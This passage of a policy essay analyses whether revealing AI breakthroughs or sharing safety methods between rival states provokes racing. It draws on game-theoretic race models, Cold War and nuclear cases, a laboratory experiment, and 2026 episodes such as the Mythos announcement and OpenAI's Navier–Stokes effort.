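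A firm that has made a breakthrough must therefore guess where its rival stands. Revealing the breakthrough will discourage a rival that is still behind. But if the rival has secretly caught up, or does so later, it will work harder because it knows how close the race is. The firm that reveals also loses an informational advantage, because its rival will then never reveal a breakthrough of its own. Kocourek found that firms reveal at once if research is difficult enough, above about 0.171 on the same scale, because the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. Below about 0.111, firms never reveal, because research is easy enough for the rival to catch up soon. In between, each firm would rather the other reveal first, and they reveal only some of the time.

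The scale is hard to apply directly, so Kocourek restates it in terms of the expected profit of a firm with no competitors that is two breakthroughs away from the patent. If that profit is less than 26.3 percent of the patent's value, because effort and delay will use up most of that value, the two competing firms would reveal at once. If it is above 34.8 percent, they would never reveal.

Evidence from drug development also suggests that the rival's position matters. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) used data on individual clinical trials to study how firms responded when a competitor announced that it had started an early trial in the same area of medicine. Firms invested less after announcements by strong rivals, whose early trials suggest that they will reach the market first. Firms invested more after announcements by weak rivals, because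 those trials suggest that the idea is promising and that another company could still get there first.

Whether a disclosure makes a rival speed up also depends on how similar the two research programmes are. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that can announce a patent application without revealing the technology. If the follower is working on something quite different, it learns little about its own chances from the leader's success, and the fear of infringing the patent discourages it. If the two programmes are very similar, the leader's success makes the follower optimistic about its own work and can prompt it to start a new project. In press releases by American firms, Angenendt and Ganglmair found more announcements of patent applications in industries where firms' research had less in common, as their model predicts,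 although they measured this indirectly from how similar the firms' products were.

The same conditions determine whether news of an American advance would deter China, and most of them suggest that China would try to catch up instead. Developers in both countries train large models in broadly similar ways, so one side's success suggests that the other can succeed too. A lead of months is also easier to contest than the head start of a strong drug company, whose rivals need years to complete their trials. A discouraged drug company can move its money to another disease, but a government that sees AI as vital to its security has no comparable alternative. Deterrence would be more plausible in a narrow area where one side had a scarce input that the other couldn't get for a decade.

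### From a warning to a shared method

Haotian Ding's model doesn't cover a state that gives its rival a safety method, and several of its results change in that case.

After a warning, outside defenders can repair the flaw whatever B does, so A gets a safety benefit in return for the risk of pursuit. But if A sends B a test for military agents, only B can use it to make its agents safer. If B never runs it, A may have provoked its rival without making anyone safer.

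The method may also lack the evidence of a hazard that restrains B. In the model, a warning always proves that a hazard is real, which raises the penalty for rushing from 3 to 6. A general test for hidden failures doesn't necessarily prove that any agent has hidden one. If B were convinced that there was no hazard, it would speed up whenever it thought the chance that A was advanced was above 30 percent, instead of 60 percent.

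If B does use the method, it changes how much B stands to lose by speeding up. Suppose B already knows that the hazard is real and would lose 6 by speeding up, with 4 from expected accidents and 2 from direct expense. A method that halved the accident risk without slowing B down would reduce the total loss to 4, and B's threshold for speeding up would fall from 60 to 40 percent. In an earlier example, an offer raised B's belief that A had a multi-day agent from 20 to 50 percent. If that agent is the milestone in question, B would keep to its planned pace without the method but speed up with it. Each time B sped up, it would add 2 points of accident risk instead of 4.

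The discount that B applies to warnings may also disappear. B is sceptical about progress because less advanced laboratories can hold the same proof and are more willing to publish it. A monitor tuned to a particular agent removes this doubt, however reluctant other advanced laboratories might be to share.

A state's willingness to share is also weaker evidence of safety if it gets something else in return. A leader might offer a method to make a summit look successful or to win a trade concession. Like the publicity in the example above, these outside rewards can make an offer attractive to A even if the pursuit it provokes would do more harm than the method does good. Sheehan proposed ending the talks if China used safety to bargain for looser export controls, which would remove one such reward.

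Unlike a warning, a method also gives B knowledge it can use. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models both this transfer and the signal. A leader can disclose interim results to show that it is committed to a project, hoping its rival will give up, but the rival can use them to close part of the gap. If the rival's results score 0.3 and it can close half of any gap, a leader that discloses results of 0.5 lifts the rival to 0.4, while one that discloses 0.9 lifts it to 0.6. When development costs are moderate and competition in the final market is weak, leaders in Gill's model disclose promising results but keep the very best secret, unless the rival can learn little from them.

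Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, found a similar pattern for finished inventions. In their model, an innovator has found a cheaper way to make a product and decides how much of it to disclose. Disclosure can persuade a competitor that the innovator is strong, but it also lets the competitor copy what is disclosed. When patents offer weak protection, the innovator discloses small improvements fully and relies mainly on secrecy for large ones. A government that gives away a safety method has even less protection, since it can't sue a foreign army for copying.

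By this logic, A would share its modest methods freely and hold back those that drew on its biggest advances. That would limit what B could copy, but not necessarily what B could infer. In Anton and Yao's model, the competitor understands the innovator's strategy and can infer the size of the whole invention from the part it sees.

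## How have rivals reacted to news that another was ahead?

Rivals have often sped up after learning that a competitor was ahead, but most had other reasons to hurry, and some had started before the news arrived. The clearest case is from September 2026, when OpenAI said that rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere had led it to start work on a famous mathematics problem. There is much less evidence for the race models' prediction that such news makes rivals careless.

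The order of events can't show what caused a rival's response. If A publishes a warning on Monday and B releases a new model on Friday, B may have set the release date months earlier. The release may also reduce the danger, for example if B gives the model only to people who repair software. Ding recommends comparing the date of a rival's response with the rival's earlier plans for computing power and releases, and not counting wider access for defenders as pursuit. The same checks are useful for older cases.

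### Sputnik and the missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After Sputnik he pushed Vanguard, an American satellite project that had fallen behind schedule. The United States failed in a launch in December and first succeeded in January 1958.

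Four months is too short to build a satellite programme from nothing. The United States had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite in 1957 or 1958. The satellite that reached orbit in January flew on an Army rocket, not on Vanguard, and the Army had first flown a version of that rocket in 1956. The government had rejected the Army's proposal to launch a satellite with it, and reversed that decision after Sputnik. So the news probably sped up the American effort, but mainly by leading the government to use work the Army had already done. It is harder to say whether the news made the effort less safe. Haste may have caused the December failure, but new rockets often failed in those years.

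Soviet leaders also exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning them out "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet leadership hoped to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. Instead, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rapidly built its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

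Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had backed up its boasts with proof. This is hard to believe, because Sputnik was proof of a Soviet lead and the Americans responded by speeding up. Their own figures also fit poorly with the idea that mistaken fear drove the whole build-up. After learning that it had ten times as many missiles as its rival, the United States still built more than 1,000. (They say it had done so by 1965, which is probably slightly early, since the force reached its full 1,054 in 1967.) The programme also started before the boasts, as Eisenhower had made intercontinental missiles a top national priority in 1955.

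The two cases also overlap. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the first Soviet intercontinental missile, so Americans received proof of Soviet progress and boasts about it in the same period. Nobody can neatly attribute America's satellites to the proof and its missiles to the boasts.

The American atomic bomb project had followed a similar course. Its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and Albert Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." But by late 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from having a bomb, and the project continued. In both cases a state built faster while it feared being behind, and kept building after it learned that it was ahead. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a reassuring disclosure may not undo the effect of an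 alarming one, because by then the rival has factories, budgets and new reasons to continue.

### South Africa and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

South Africa, whose hidden bomb programme set off no race, put secrecy ahead of speed from 1971 and stored its finished bombs without testing them in public. (Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear, but South Africa's bombs were simpler fission weapons.)

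But South Africa kept only part of the secret. The United States was suspicious because South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors, and American exports of nuclear fuel to the country stopped. In 1977 the Soviet Union spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert and told Washington. The superpowers responded with diplomatic pressure. They already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few South African ones gave them no reason to race, and South Africa's neighbours weren't able to. Openness might well have led to the same result as secrecy.

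Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute most members' restraint to the wide, publicly known gap in capability between them and the nuclear states, and mention Argentina and Brazil as countries that could build a bomb but don't. They consider North Korea, where enmity is unusually high, an exception.

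Knowledge of the gap is only one of several reasons for this restraint. Treaty members also gain technology, and many have a nuclear-armed ally or fear sanctions and attack if they cheat. Argentina and Brazil are also weak evidence that knowing about the gap leads to restraint. The existing powers' lead was just as obvious in the 1970s and 1980s, when both countries ran nuclear programmes outside full international inspection. They began inspecting each other's facilities in 1991 and joined the treaty later that decade. This suggests each cared more about the other's progress than about the superpowers' distant lead.

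Emery-Xu and colleagues offered these four cases only as illustrations. A real test of their model would need a list of technology races chosen without regard to how they ended, and a measure of how much safety each side gave up. The evidence from the historical cases is mostly about speed and numbers of weapons.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) measured the choice between speed and safety more directly in a laboratory game. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they recruited 471 people online and had pairs of them play rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

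In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a player forward faster and gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the rival did.

| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe | Steps forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than anyone could expect to earn from the rounds themselves. But a winner who had taken risks might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds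 had a 40 percent chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found almost no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour, and it did not. People did choose Unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum was only 10 percent, a condition the researchers added later.

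The strongest other pattern they found was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. Suppose a player chose Safe in the last round and would have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe in the next if the rival had also chosen Safe. In their fullest analysis, that chance rises to about 65 percent if the rival chose Unsafe instead.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the same even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, and players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. In the type of analysis planned in advance, the effects of position and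 of the rival's last choice both fell just short of significance. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking, and less to the idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

The experiment can't show what happens when someone learns that they are behind. Every player could see both positions throughout the race, along with the rival's last choice, earnings and accumulated risk, so there is no comparison group that lacked this information. A better test of this would hide the rival's position from half of the pairs, then reveal it to some of them midway.

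The rules may also have encouraged laggards to take risks. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe and collect the extra points without risking one. In a race to deploy military AI, a reckless laggard could be hurt by its own system and would endanger everyone else. The experiment left out that shared danger, the central concern of the race models.

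### OpenAI after the Mythos warning

The best-known recent warning in the AI industry came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not plan a general release.

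The announcement revealed more than the warning in Ding's model, which reveals only that a danger exists. Anthropic also published test scores comparing Mythos with its previous best model, so competitors didn't have to guess at its progress. Google, a competitor, was among the partners and could use Mythos directly.

OpenAI's most visible response came a week later, when it expanded a programme that gives verified security workers fewer restrictions and offered the most trusted of them a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). SecureWorld wrote in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) that OpenAI "has answered" Anthropic.

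The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic's announcement, but OpenAI had started the programme in February, two months before the announcement. It had been funding work on cyber defence since 2023 and had begun a private trial of a tool for finding and fixing software flaws about six months earlier. OpenAI said it was preparing for its own more capable models over the next few months. Ding concludes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. The announcement may have affected the date or the publicity but not the plan.

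It is also not obvious that OpenAI was chasing Anthropic. Giving thousands of defenders better tools should lead them to repair more flaws, which is what Anthropic wanted. But GPT-5.4-Cyber could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which attackers want to do too. To tell, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI had moved people or chips from safety work to capability work, or brought forward a training run, and neither company's announcement covers that.

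OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview that Ding cites. If he meant it, he thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger for commercial gain, which would have given him less reason to fear Mythos or to chase it. But a chief executive worried about a competitor's lead might say the same thing in public, so the remark is poor evidence of what OpenAI did next.

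The benefit to defenders is easier to document. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

### Reactions in China

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims about its strongest model. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, found few who loudly doubted the model's abilities. One popular technology account pointed out that Anthropic would not let people use the model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is". Another writer worried that Chinese developers would find it harder to learn from American models if companies stopped offering the best ones to the public.

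Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC were more concerned about who had access to Mythos. American companies in Project Glasswing could use it to find and repair flaws, while Chinese companies would have to protect the same kinds of software on their own. The analysts expected the gap between the two countries' security industries to widen. Mythos is a difficult test of how a rival reacts to information, because China learned at the same time that an American company was ahead and that Chinese companies could not have the tool. Either fact could have led them to build a similar tool.

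Two days after Anthropic announced Mythos, Tencent published *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026), a post about flaws it had found that were previously unknown to the software's makers. The post opened by describing Anthropic's announcement. Tencent had probably done most of the work already, since two days is very little time to find and write up 33 such flaws. The announcement may still have affected when Tencent published and how it introduced the results.

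The Beijing security company 360 is the best candidate for a rival that tried to catch up, although its work also began before the news. According to an April report in Insurance Journal (2026), 360 had been announcing AI tools for finding flaws since earlier in the year and claimed to have found almost 1,000. Eugenio Benincasa, the researcher behind the report, thought that 360 was presenting itself as a direct competitor to Mythos, and that its progress was significant even if it had overstated some of its claims.

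In June, 360 presented two tools as China's answer to Mythos. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others", according to Quartz (2026). He said the tools had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, but Reuters could not verify these figures. He also admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind in basic capability. "We cannot afford to wait," he said, according to The Decoder. The company tried to make up for the gap by combining several models with its own security data and automated tools.

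In his speech, Zhou cited a rival's lead as a reason to hurry. But he also had products to sell, and comparing them to Mythos was good advertising. Nobody outside 360 knows whether the company spent more after April than it had planned. Its tools can protect Chinese systems as well as attack foreign ones, so any increase would be partly defensive.

A member of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore, according to a New York Times report relayed in Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. Anthropic refused. American officials were alarmed by the request and told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

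By August, Chinese officials privately feared that the United States could use Mythos as a cyber weapon, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They were drafting possible sanctions against American AI companies in case Washington acted first, but they also wanted a "win-win" tone for the coming AI talks. The news of an American lead, together with the refusal to share it, was followed by a request, rival products, preparations for retaliation and an interest in diplomacy. In the race models, a laggard can choose only between speed and safety. A government can respond in other ways, although its companies may still speed up as well.

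Some Chinese researchers feel forced to race. In a September blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu Shengyu of the developer DeepSeek wrote that slowing down would be pointless because other companies would build the same systems anyway, and that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was describing years of competition, not a response to one disclosure, and he did not say that DeepSeek had given up any precautions.

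### The Navier–Stokes rumour

OpenAI has described one of its own reactions in unusual detail. The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the best-known in mathematics.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. The same day, they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. After about 100 AI agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, found a solution on September 5, about 88 hours after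 the work began. Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

OpenAI named the rumour as a cause and gave the date it acted, which is much stronger evidence of a reaction than a press release that follows a competitor's by a week. It also cited a sudden improvement in the model, which it had been training only since August 28. OpenAI would probably have tried such a model on famous problems before long anyway. The rumour may therefore have affected which week OpenAI started and how much computing power it used more than whether it tried at all.

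The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had been working on equations in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster gave Scientific American a different account, saying that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and alleging that it turned to the version with an outside force after hearing about his work. OpenAI says that it gave separate groups of agents every official version of the problem. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force.

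The dispute matters a great deal for credit, but less for understanding how rivals react. OpenAI says the rumour started its effort, while Buckmaster says it redirected an existing one. Either way, OpenAI changed its work within days because of news about someone else's progress, without having seen a proof or even a precise statement of the result. If Buckmaster is right, the news also showed OpenAI which approach was promising.

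The episode is weaker evidence about whether such reactions are dangerous. OpenAI said that it kept the agents under the same monitoring and isolation as in its other tests of advanced models, and trying to solve a mathematics problem is far less dangerous than rushing a weapon into service. OpenAI could also respond easily because it already had the model and the chips. A state that learned of a rival's military agent might need years to build its own, and would have more reason to skip tests.

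OpenAI was racing against a result that its competitors had not announced and, as far as it later learned, did not have. A rumour had led it to believe that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes. When it contacted them on September 6 to propose a joint release, it learned that they had solved the Euler problem with an outside force. The US Air Force had made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. OpenAI might have made a smaller effort after a precise announcement in August, or it might have learned from the announcement exactly how much was left to do.

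## Can cheaper safety outweigh the signal?

An offer of safety methods would give a rival a reason to hurry, as the Navier–Stokes rumour gave OpenAI, but it would also make safety cheaper. In a worked version of the race model, telling both sides everything about each other's capability cancels the benefit of a 24 percent cut in the cost of safety. A larger cut still leaves the race safer than before. But cheaper safety can also do harm, and an offer may change how hostile the rivals are.

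### Putting a price on safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, total safety costs every team one point of its score. A shared method lowers that price, so the calculation needs a symbol for the cost of safety, λ (lambda):

score = capability − λ × safety

If λ is 0.5, a team that takes every precaution gives up half a point. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study a similar loss, which they call a "safety tax", in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. The illustrative calculation below uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas but is not a result they published.

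Dividing both teams' scores by λ doesn't change who wins:

score/λ = capability/λ − safety

This is the original race again, except that capability now runs from 0 to µ/λ instead of from 0 to µ. Cutting the cost of safety for both teams therefore has the same effect as raising µ. Skill matters more, skipping precautions matters less, and the risk falls whatever the teams know about each other. For two teams, as long as µ is at least λ(1 + e), the chance of disaster is

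private information: λ²(1 + e)² / (3µ²)

public information: eλ/µ − (eλ)² / (3µ²)

The table gives the results when enmity (e) is 1 and µ is 2.

| Cost of safety (λ) | Risk if capabilities stay private | Risk if capabilities become public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 0.9 | 27.0% | 38.3% |
| 0.764 | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 22.9% |

Suppose capabilities are private before the offer, so the risk starts at 33.3 percent. A method that lowers λ to 0.764 would cut the risk to 19.5 percent if sharing it revealed nothing about capabilities. If the exchange also revealed both teams' capabilities, the risk would return to 33.3 percent. If the method cut the cost by 10 percent and the exchange revealed both capabilities, the teams would have been better off without the exchange. If the method halved the cost, the teams would gain even with both capabilities revealed, but they would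 lose most of the possible benefit.

Few offers reveal everything. As a crude approximation, we can assume that an offer either exposes both sides' capabilities before they choose their level of safety or exposes nothing. A 10 percent cut in the cost of safety then lowers the average risk only if the chance of exposure is below about 56 percent.

### When only the rival's safety gets cheaper

So far, both teams have received the cheaper method at the same time. But a team that offers its method already has it, so the offer lowers only the rival's cost. To model this, let the leader's cost be λ_L and the laggard's be λ_F, and suppose each team knows the other's capability.

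The leader is ahead by ∆ and chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake only if its own safety is below (λ_L × s − ∆)/λ_F, and its expected payoff from winning is about the same number. If it accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader picks the highest level of safety at which the laggard would still accept defeat:

s = ∆ / (λ_L − (1 − e)λ_F), up to a maximum of 1.

If the denominator is zero or negative, the laggard always prefers defeat and the leader can take every precaution. If both costs are 1, the formula reduces to the earlier ∆/e.

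Suppose enmity is 0.5 and A leads B by 0.1. A has a method that lowers its cost of safety to 0.5, while B's cost remains 1. A can choose total safety because B could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.4, and B would prefer the 0.5 it gets from A's safe victory.

Now A gives B the method. B could overtake a fully careful A with a safety of almost 0.8, which is much better for B than the 0.5 it gets by losing. To deter B, A has to speed up by cutting its own safety to 0.4. B would then need to drop below 0.2 to win, while losing is worth 0.2, so it stays behind. A still wins, but the risk of disaster rises from zero to 60 percent. This happens because the method makes B's threat to overtake credible, when previously B's precautions slowed it too much.

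The method still raised A's safety overall. Before A invented it, both sides faced a cost of 1, and A's safety would have been only 0.2. The invention raised A's safety to 1, and sharing the method reversed three-quarters of that gain.

The damage depends heavily on enmity. The next table keeps A's lead at 0.1 and its cost at 0.5.

| Enmity | A's safety if B pays 1 | A's safety after the gift |
|---|---|---|
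| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At low enmity, B is content to let A win. At an enmity of 1, B gets nothing from A's victory and would overtake at any level of safety, so making precautions less burdensome makes no difference. Sharing the method does the most harm at intermediate levels of enmity, where B's decision is close. A large lead also removes the problem. At an enmity of 0.5, A could give the method away and keep total safety with a lead of 0.25 or more.

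A gift from B to A works better. If B had invented the method and kept it to itself, so that A still paid 1, A's safety would be about 0.13. If B shared it, A's safety would triple to 0.4.

### If the loser deploys too

Under these rules, B's safety matters only if B wins. But an army that comes second will probably deploy its AI too, and a cheaper safety method then protects everyone from that army's accidents.

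Suppose B deploys after losing and is willing to give up 0.3 points of performance for precautions. That gives B a safety of 0.3 if each unit of safety takes 1 point of performance, as it does without the gift, and 0.6 if it takes half a point, as it does with the gift. If accidents on the two sides are independent, the chance of avoiding both is A's safety times B's, which is 1 × 0.3, or 30 percent, without the gift and 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent, with it. The gift still does harm, but far less than when only the winner counted. If A's lead were 0.15 instead of 0.1, A would choose a safety of 0.6 after the gift, and the chance of avoiding both accidents would rise from 30 to 36 percent.

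This rough calculation leaves out the earlier finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that each side takes less care when the loser's safety also matters. *Information in risky technology races*, their general summary, recommends that policymakers concerned about disasters caused by losers pay more attention to the most capable competitors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. A gift from the United States to China would follow this advice only in fields where China was ahead.

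### Risk compensation

People often respond to a safer machine by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post whose running example is AI, uses aviation to explain why the effect can be large or small. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early improvements in safety probably caused more deaths by making flight worth the risk. Later ones saved lives, because an airline has little to gain from flying recklessly. Racing drivers, by contrast, can win a race with a slightly faster lap, so they use much of any safety improvement to drive faster.

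The post's model does not require a competitor. A laboratory chooses how capable an AI system to deploy, and gets nothing if the system causes a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of survival is exp(−C/S), where C is capability and S is the amount of safety work, and the laboratory's payoff without a catastrophe is C + 1. It does best with C = S − 1. With one unit of safety work, it deploys nothing and survival is certain. The chance of survival falls to 61 percent with two units and 47 percent with four. This result depends on the assumption that more capability is always worth having. Once the laboratory is near the most capability it can use, further safety work does reduce the danger.

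Rivalry can strengthen this effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time and decide when to deploy it. Each can wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also to cause a disaster that hurts both states. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, deployment is safe.

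In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version. If that chance is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy it. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back until it catches up. Above about 20 percent, both can wait while one is ahead, and if they draw level they deploy a weaker version that they understand better.

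The draft by Stafford and colleagues, which they call preliminary, gives enough numbers to calculate the overall risk of disaster. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 25 percent risk, neither state uses it before mastering the technology, so the race has about a 4 percent chance of ending in disaster. If a safety method lowers the deployment risk to 15 percent, both states use that version at once, and the chance of disaster rises to about 16 percent. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available to them.

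When states are more hostile to each other, they already deploy dangerous versions of a technology, so a safer version is more likely to reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues give autonomous weapons as a case where a small safety improvement could backfire. Major militaries have held back from fielding weapons with no human in the loop because they fear horrific mistakes, and a partial advance might persuade them that the weapons were safe enough. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until the results would reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

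Their model also includes a case where helping a laggard catch up makes the race safer. If enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning, the laggard takes risks to try to win with it. Once it has caught up, it can achieve the same performance with less risk. Under those conditions, the know-how in a gift might reduce the risks a rival takes because it is behind.

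In a related working paper, Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe (2022) are less pessimistic about safety research making matters worse. They study the safety-performance trade-off, which is the best performance a developer can get at each level of safety. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that after a breakthrough, a company could keep its old performance and be safer, but competition pushes it to trade some of the added safety for performance. This can use up the whole safety benefit. A net increase in risk requires two restrictive assumptions, about how the improvement scales and how performance determines the winner, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice. Safety improvements always help when companies are already as fast as they can be, because they have nothing to gain by taking more risk.

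The two papers may differ because Stafford and colleagues let states leave a technology unused. A small improvement can then lead every state to deploy a weapon that none deployed before. An offer between governments should therefore be judged partly by whether the rival already uses the kind of system that the method makes safer. Offering B a test for target-recognition software is better if B's army has already fielded the software than if the test would give B the confidence to field it.

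### Safer research or a safer race?

Cheaper safety can also undermine an agreement to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh found that firms pace themselves more readily when safety research is fast and when getting ahead of it is dangerous. A shared method could encourage pacing by speeding up safety research, or discourage it by making it less dangerous to get ahead.

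In the earlier example, where safety research advances at half of full speed, firms can't sustain pacing if the danger of getting ahead is below 5 percent a year. Suppose the danger is 6 percent and both firms are pacing, which carries no risk in the model. A shared method that cut the danger to 4 percent would lead both to race. If they stayed ahead of safety research for ten years, their chance of disaster would be about 33 percent. But if the method also sped up safety research to 70 percent of full speed, the threshold would fall to 3 percent and the firms could keep pacing.

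By this reasoning, giving a rival a monitor that catches most of an agent's misconduct is riskier than giving it tools that help its researchers understand why agents misbehave. The distinction is hard to apply, since a good monitor also produces data for research.

More effort on safety may also achieve little if nobody slows down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which three laboratories compete and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Raising the share of computing power that every laboratory spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowered the risk to 53.6 percent, while a common rule on the pace of research lowered it to 4.1 percent. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages. A more efficient safety method would let laboratories get more safety from the same computing power, but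 each would still gain as much as before from finishing first. Gan makes this point about the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which has layers of safety controls and audits but no limit on speed.

A safety method that saves B's engineers a year of work frees them to do something else. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that extra resources always make firms develop AI sooner, but their effect on the danger depends on the number of competitors. With few competitors, extra resources may make the race safer because firms spend some of them on precautions. This is mildly encouraging for a contest between two states.

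### Could an offer make rivals less hostile?

Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology as a way to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. In the formula above for public information, where both sides know each other's capability, enmity and the cost of safety appear only multiplied together, so a 20 percent fall in either reduces the risk by the same amount.

Suppose enmity is 0.8, µ is 2 and capabilities are private, so the risk is 27.0 percent. An offer then lowers the cost of safety for both sides to 0.764 and reveals all capabilities. If enmity stays the same, the risk barely changes, rising to 27.4 percent. If the offer reduces enmity to 0.7, the risk falls to 24.4 percent, but if it makes the rivals more suspicious and raises enmity to 0.9, the risk rises to 30.4 percent. A modest change in enmity can therefore determine whether the offer reduces the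 risk.

A friendly gesture reduces suspicion only if a hostile state would be less likely to make it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that states can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a version in which two states meet twice, and each decides whether to cooperate without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile. Both kinds lose if the other side exploits them, but only hostile states prefer exploiting a partner to cooperating with it.

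What cooperation in the first meeting can prove depends on how much is at stake. If too little is at stake, a hostile state will cooperate to set up a bigger betrayal later. If too much is at stake, even a benign state won't take the risk. Yoder and Haynes's payoffs can be used to calculate the range of stakes at which only a benign state would cooperate. If each side thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, the first meeting must be 40 to 67 percent as important as the second. If the chance is 10 percent, the range is only 20 to 25 percent. As Kydd argued, there is always some gesture of the right size, but the range is narrow when states distrust each other.

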